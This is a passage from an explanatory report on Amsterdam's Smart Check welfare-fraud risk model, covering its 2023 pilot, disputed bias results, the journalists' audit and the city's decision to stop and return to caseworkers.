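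A model is also easier to examine than caseworkers are. The city could run the same applications through Smart Check before and after reweighting and compare the results group by group. It cannot do that with caseworkers, who may judge the same file differently on different days. In its reply to the Court of Audit, the city agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and added that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

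This is a strong argument against rejecting a model just because it has some bias. It is a weaker argument for Smart Check, because the measurements relied on subjective labels. A single model also applies the same mistake to every application, whereas different caseworkers' mistakes may partly cancel out. The critics were not defending the caseworkers either. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always maintained that the existing system discriminated.

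### Strict conditions or a ban

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that advises on the ethics of algorithms, took a middle position in November 2023. It had convened a committee of experts and interested parties to discuss Rotterdam's model, and *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) set out the committee's non-binding advice. The report concerned re-examinations of people already on welfare, so it did not assess Smart Check, but the committee addressed its advice to all municipalities considering such methods.

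The committee found profiling acceptable under strict conditions. Staff had to be able to explain the selection from start to finish, which ruled out Rotterdam's boosted decision trees. The committee said municipalities should combine the algorithm with criteria chosen by experts and with random checks, so that investigators do not keep looking only where they have looked before. It also wanted re-examinations to work more like a service that helps people correct mistakes, and it set higher requirements where they remained strict controls.

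Smart Check would have met some of these conditions. It was explainable and used neither gender nor postal code, both of which the committee rejected. But the city's register entry mentions no random checks, and the investigators' powers made the process closer to strict control than to service. El Aazani and colleagues listed age as a usable variable, the opposite of the Participation Council's conclusion.

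In its 2023 briefing, Amnesty International called for a binding human rights test, a ban on using ethnicity or nationality as a criterion in risk profiles, and a ban on black-box algorithms in high-risk areas such as welfare. Smart Check came fairly close to meeting those demands. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International went further and called for a ban on all risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration, including systems based on simple rules.

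Amnesty International argues that past data on welfare and crime reflect unequal treatment, and that removing nationality and its obvious proxies does not solve this. Officials check some groups more often, find more violations there, and may use those findings to train the next model, which reinforces the profiling. Random checks partly remedy this feedback loop, but Amnesty also considers it a mistake to treat random samples as ground truth for building risk profiles. It rejects fairness corrections such as reweighting because they substitute a statistical adjustment for dealing with the inequality itself.

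Amnesty International claims that systems like Smart Check inevitably discriminate. That goes further than the evidence from Amsterdam supports, since reweighting nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants in testing. Amnesty's criticism of human review, Amsterdam's main protection against wrong flags, applies more directly. It objects that the unequal treatment happens before an employee opens the file, because the model has already singled out the applicant as a suspect.

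## The live pilot, the decision to stop and the journalists' audit

In the live pilot of 2023, unlike the pre-pilot test, a flag had real consequences for the applicant.

### How the pilot worked

The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It listed four goals on openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform: detecting unlawful applications more effectively, lowering the proportion of false positives, reducing bias, and making the decision process easier to explain.

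Sources give different dates for the pilot. The city's Algorithm Register entry gives April to July 2023, but the city wrote it before the pilot had finished, so July may only have been the planned end. The city's 2024 account on openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. April to August seems the safest choice.

The accounts differ on a more important point, which is what the caseworkers were doing. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot started with a limited set of applicants, and a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, writes that the model checked all incoming applications and fully replaced the caseworker process. The register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, since the city wrote there that every application would go to Smart Check and described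 no parallel review by caseworkers. Perhaps the pilot began with parallel reviews and later dropped them, or the human reviewer was the Enforcement employee.

If caseworkers did not judge the same applications as the model, any comparison of their performance relies on caseworker figures from an earlier period, and a change in who applied could look like a change in performance. Nobody would have been looking systematically for applications that the model should have flagged but didn't, either.

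### Two accounts of the results

Smart Check was supposed to produce fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the likelihood of finding an application worth investigating barely changed compared with the caseworker process. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, by a margin Lighthouse Reports called substantial. When the city tested the first model, it had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

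The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation at the end of 2023, and the number of false positives had decreased. The evaluators could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

The two accounts of performance may be closer than they look. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 applications:

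| | Caseworkers | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 32 | 48 |
| Wrongly flagged | 38 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 54% | 52% |

In this example, Smart Check finds 50% more applications worth investigating, and a slightly smaller share of its flags are wrong. It would be equally fair for the city to call that better performance and for Lighthouse Reports to write that investigations rose while the chance of a flag being right hardly changed.

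The number of people wrongly flagged still rises, from 38 to 52, so the city's statement that false positives decreased would be true only of their proportion. The city could plausibly have confused the two, since its goal was a lower proportion. If the number did fall while investigations rose, flags must have become much more reliable, and the two accounts contradict each other. Neither the city's summary nor Lighthouse Reports' article gives the number of flags, which would settle the question. The city's summary also does not mention whether investigations increased, although reducing them was one of the main reasons for building the model.

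### Could the gaps be due to chance?

How easily chance could explain a 22% gap depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table shows the gap in standard errors for three assumed levels of wrong flags, on the assumption that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. One standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap in standard errors |
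|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 2.1 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. A model that treated men and women identically would still produce a gap of at least 1.4 standard errors, in either direction, about one time in six. So the result for women could be due to chance unless the model was wrongly flagging close to a fifth of all applicants. "Inconclusive" is a defensible reading of this result, and Trouw accurately wrote that the city failed to develop an algorithm that was "fair beyond doubt".

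Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed for most of the groups it examined. But the groups overlap. Many applicants without Dutch citizenship also lack a Western nationality, for instance, so the reversals for those two groups are not independent evidence.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports suspected that the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training files than among ordinary applications. This would explain the extra investigations, and the city could easily have fixed it by raising the threshold. But it wouldn't explain why the pre-pilot test didn't also produce too many flags, if the city ran that test on ordinary applications with the same threshold.

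The lower base rate does not explain why the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often in the pilot, because it should have had the opposite effect. Even if reweighting had given both groups a false positive share of 13.7% in the test files, a sound non-Dutch application would still have been more likely to be flagged than a sound Dutch one (34% versus 26%). In a population where 93% of both groups' applications are sound, those rates would produce false positive shares of 32% and 24%. These shares are probably far too high, because the archive consisted of people who had already aroused suspicion, but non-Dutch applicants should still have been wrongly flagged more often than Dutch applicants.

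A change in the mix of applicants is a more likely cause. Reweighting changes only the training records, so a model that is balanced on the people in those records can easily be unbalanced on later applicants. For example, if Dutch applicants in 2023 had several addresses on file more often than the Dutch people in the archive, their scores would have been higher and more of them would have passed the threshold.

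The gap between men and women is harder to explain, because the team's weights did not depend on sex. The bias against parents could have caused it if most of the parents who applied were women. But parenthood is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in testing, reweighting widened the gap for parents without removing the bias against men.

The employees who judged the flags may also have contributed to the pilot's pattern of more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. The city had found the same pattern in its caseworker process. If employees more readily cleared women and Dutch applicants, these groups would appear to receive too many wrong flags whether a caseworker or a model had selected them. The main evidence against this is that the experts who rechecked the pre-pilot flags found the opposite pattern. For that to be the cause, employees would have had to judge real cases differently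 from test cases. The city could have tested this by having a second employee judge the same files without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality.

### How the journalists tested the model

Lighthouse Reports requested documents, code and data from Amsterdam in early 2023, while finishing its investigation of Rotterdam's model. It had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam handed over everything at once and invited the journalists to an online meeting. *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence, before the pilot, that it had built a fair system.

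The journalists could use the model files to enter the 15 features for a made-up welfare applicant and see the score. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the journalists could not see whom the model had flagged in Amsterdam or check whether the flags were right.

To get around this, the journalists wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only the total numbers of true and false positives and negatives for eight demographic divisions. The city supplied these totals for three datasets (the training and test records, the pre-pilot applications and the pilot applications) and for the model before and after reweighting. The work took eight months, and Lighthouse Reports believes nobody had audited a system of this kind in this way before.

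The arrangement let the journalists ask questions that the city had not asked, which is how they discovered the bias against parents. The model files alone would not have revealed it. The curve for housing situation, for example, shows how many points a certain kind of household adds to the score, but not how many parents live in such households or how often their flags turn out to be wrong.

Lighthouse Reports also acknowledged weaknesses in the method. The city ran the tests itself, so it could in principle have returned false numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and their results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had never published. The city also had little apparent reason to invent figures that made its own pilot look so bad.

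Lighthouse Reports was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Amsterdam could not reconstruct which records had been used to train the model and which had been set aside to test it. Models tend to do better on records they were trained on, so if any of those ended up in the rerun test set, the model would look more accurate than it was. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same. A small error could hide a remaining difference between two groups reported as almost equal, but it matters little for a gap as wide as the first model's near doubling of wrong flags for people with non-Western nationalities.

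### The decision to stop

By the autumn of 2023, members of the team were uncomfortable about testing the model further on people who could suffer real consequences. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and refine the model rather than give up on it.

A longer pilot could have shown whether the gap between men and women was due to chance. The pilot processed roughly 320 applications a month, so another year would have added about 3,800. If the wrong-flag shares had stayed at 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the gap over the whole period would have been 2.6 standard errors, enough to rule out chance with some confidence. But the team also wanted to change the model, and results from before and after a change cannot simply be combined. Hundreds more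 people might also have been investigated unnecessarily. The city could have reduced that harm by running the model in the background while caseworkers made the real selections, as long as somebody checked the flagged files without consequences for the applicants.

Hans de Zwart formally advised the city to stop in early November. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The pilot had already ended by September, so in practice he decided not to extend it or develop the model further. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The Pulitzer Center reported that a few months later he told the council he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him for it.

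The first of these reasons is that the city could not prove the model was fair, and the second is the political consequences if it turned out to be very unfair. The first sets a standard that no system could meet. Even with 2,700 men and 2,700 women, a test could not reliably distinguish a wrong-flag share of 10% from one of 11%. Testing can only show that a gap is probably smaller than a certain size, and politicians have to decide what size they can accept, as the Court of Audit had advised that autumn.

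A council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found, which was held in March. On 17 April, council members agreed with Groot Wassink's decision to stop. Lighthouse Reports has also dated the end of the project to the autumn of 2024, but the city's record makes April more likely.

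A second pilot would also have faced a new legal difficulty. European privacy law prohibits decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless national legislation allows them. Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the European Court of Justice read this ban broadly on 7 December 2023. It ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself such a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. In March 2024 the Dutch government's lawyers concluded that selecting someone for an extra check based on a profile probably fell under the ban, and no Dutch sector had a law that permitted it.

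The Dutch data protection authority took a milder view that October. It advised that public bodies could profile people without special legislation if they met five conditions, including checks for discrimination beforehand and periodically, and meaningful human involvement before any consequences followed. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, finds this advice questionable. She is also vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved Smart Check. The authority had not yet given its advice when the council voted in April 2024, so a new pilot would have been legally risky even if the first had gone well.

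The city never told council members exactly what the project had cost. It later gave the journalists an estimate of €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract, and warned that the total was uncertain because existing staff had done much of the work. The projected savings of €2.4 million a year would have covered this within three months, excluding running costs, but they depended on the model selecting applications better than caseworkers did, which the pilot did not clearly show. Elisabeth IJmker, the Green Party council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could instead have spent the money hiring people to have personal contact with residents.

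### Back to the caseworkers

Without Smart Check, the city went back to the caseworker process. Loek Berkers, the data scientist, found this hard to accept. To him it was "a bit like no decision", since the old process had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, the ethical-AI consultant, largely agreed.

They have a point about bias. On sex and nationality, the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, so bias alone gave the city little reason to prefer either. The increase in investigations was a better reason to return to caseworkers, since doing so probably spared some people an unnecessary check. A higher threshold might have achieved the same, but the city would have had to test it first.

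The city did make plans to examine its staff's bias. In December 2023 the council passed a motion that asked, among other things, how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications. In mid-2024 Groot Wassink drafted the reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. He wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every human has it. He announced a pilot in which Enforcement would continue to investigate people on the basis of signals and also check some people at random.

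Random checks would give an estimate of how common faults are in the files of people whom nobody suspects, which Smart Check's training archive lacked. Suppose that random checks find faults in 10% of both men's and women's files, while caseworkers refer 9% of women and 6% of men for investigation. A difference in faults then couldn't explain the difference in referrals, but without the random sample that explanation would remain possible.

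A sample of this kind has to be fairly large. With 250 random checks for each sex, the margin of error around a fault rate of 10% would be nearly four percentage points. Each check also burdens someone whom the city has no reason to suspect, which is what Smart Check was supposed to prevent. Because the city does not ask about or record applicants' origin, the checks, like the tests of Smart Check, could not distinguish the children of migrants from other applicants.

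Complaints are a poor substitute for such a test. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how the welfare department's staff had treated people. Since 2020 it had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject description. An applicant asked for bank statements cannot see whether a caseworker would have asked the same of someone with a similar file, so biased selection could go on for years without producing many complaints.

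The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process. By June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, it had postponed publication several times.
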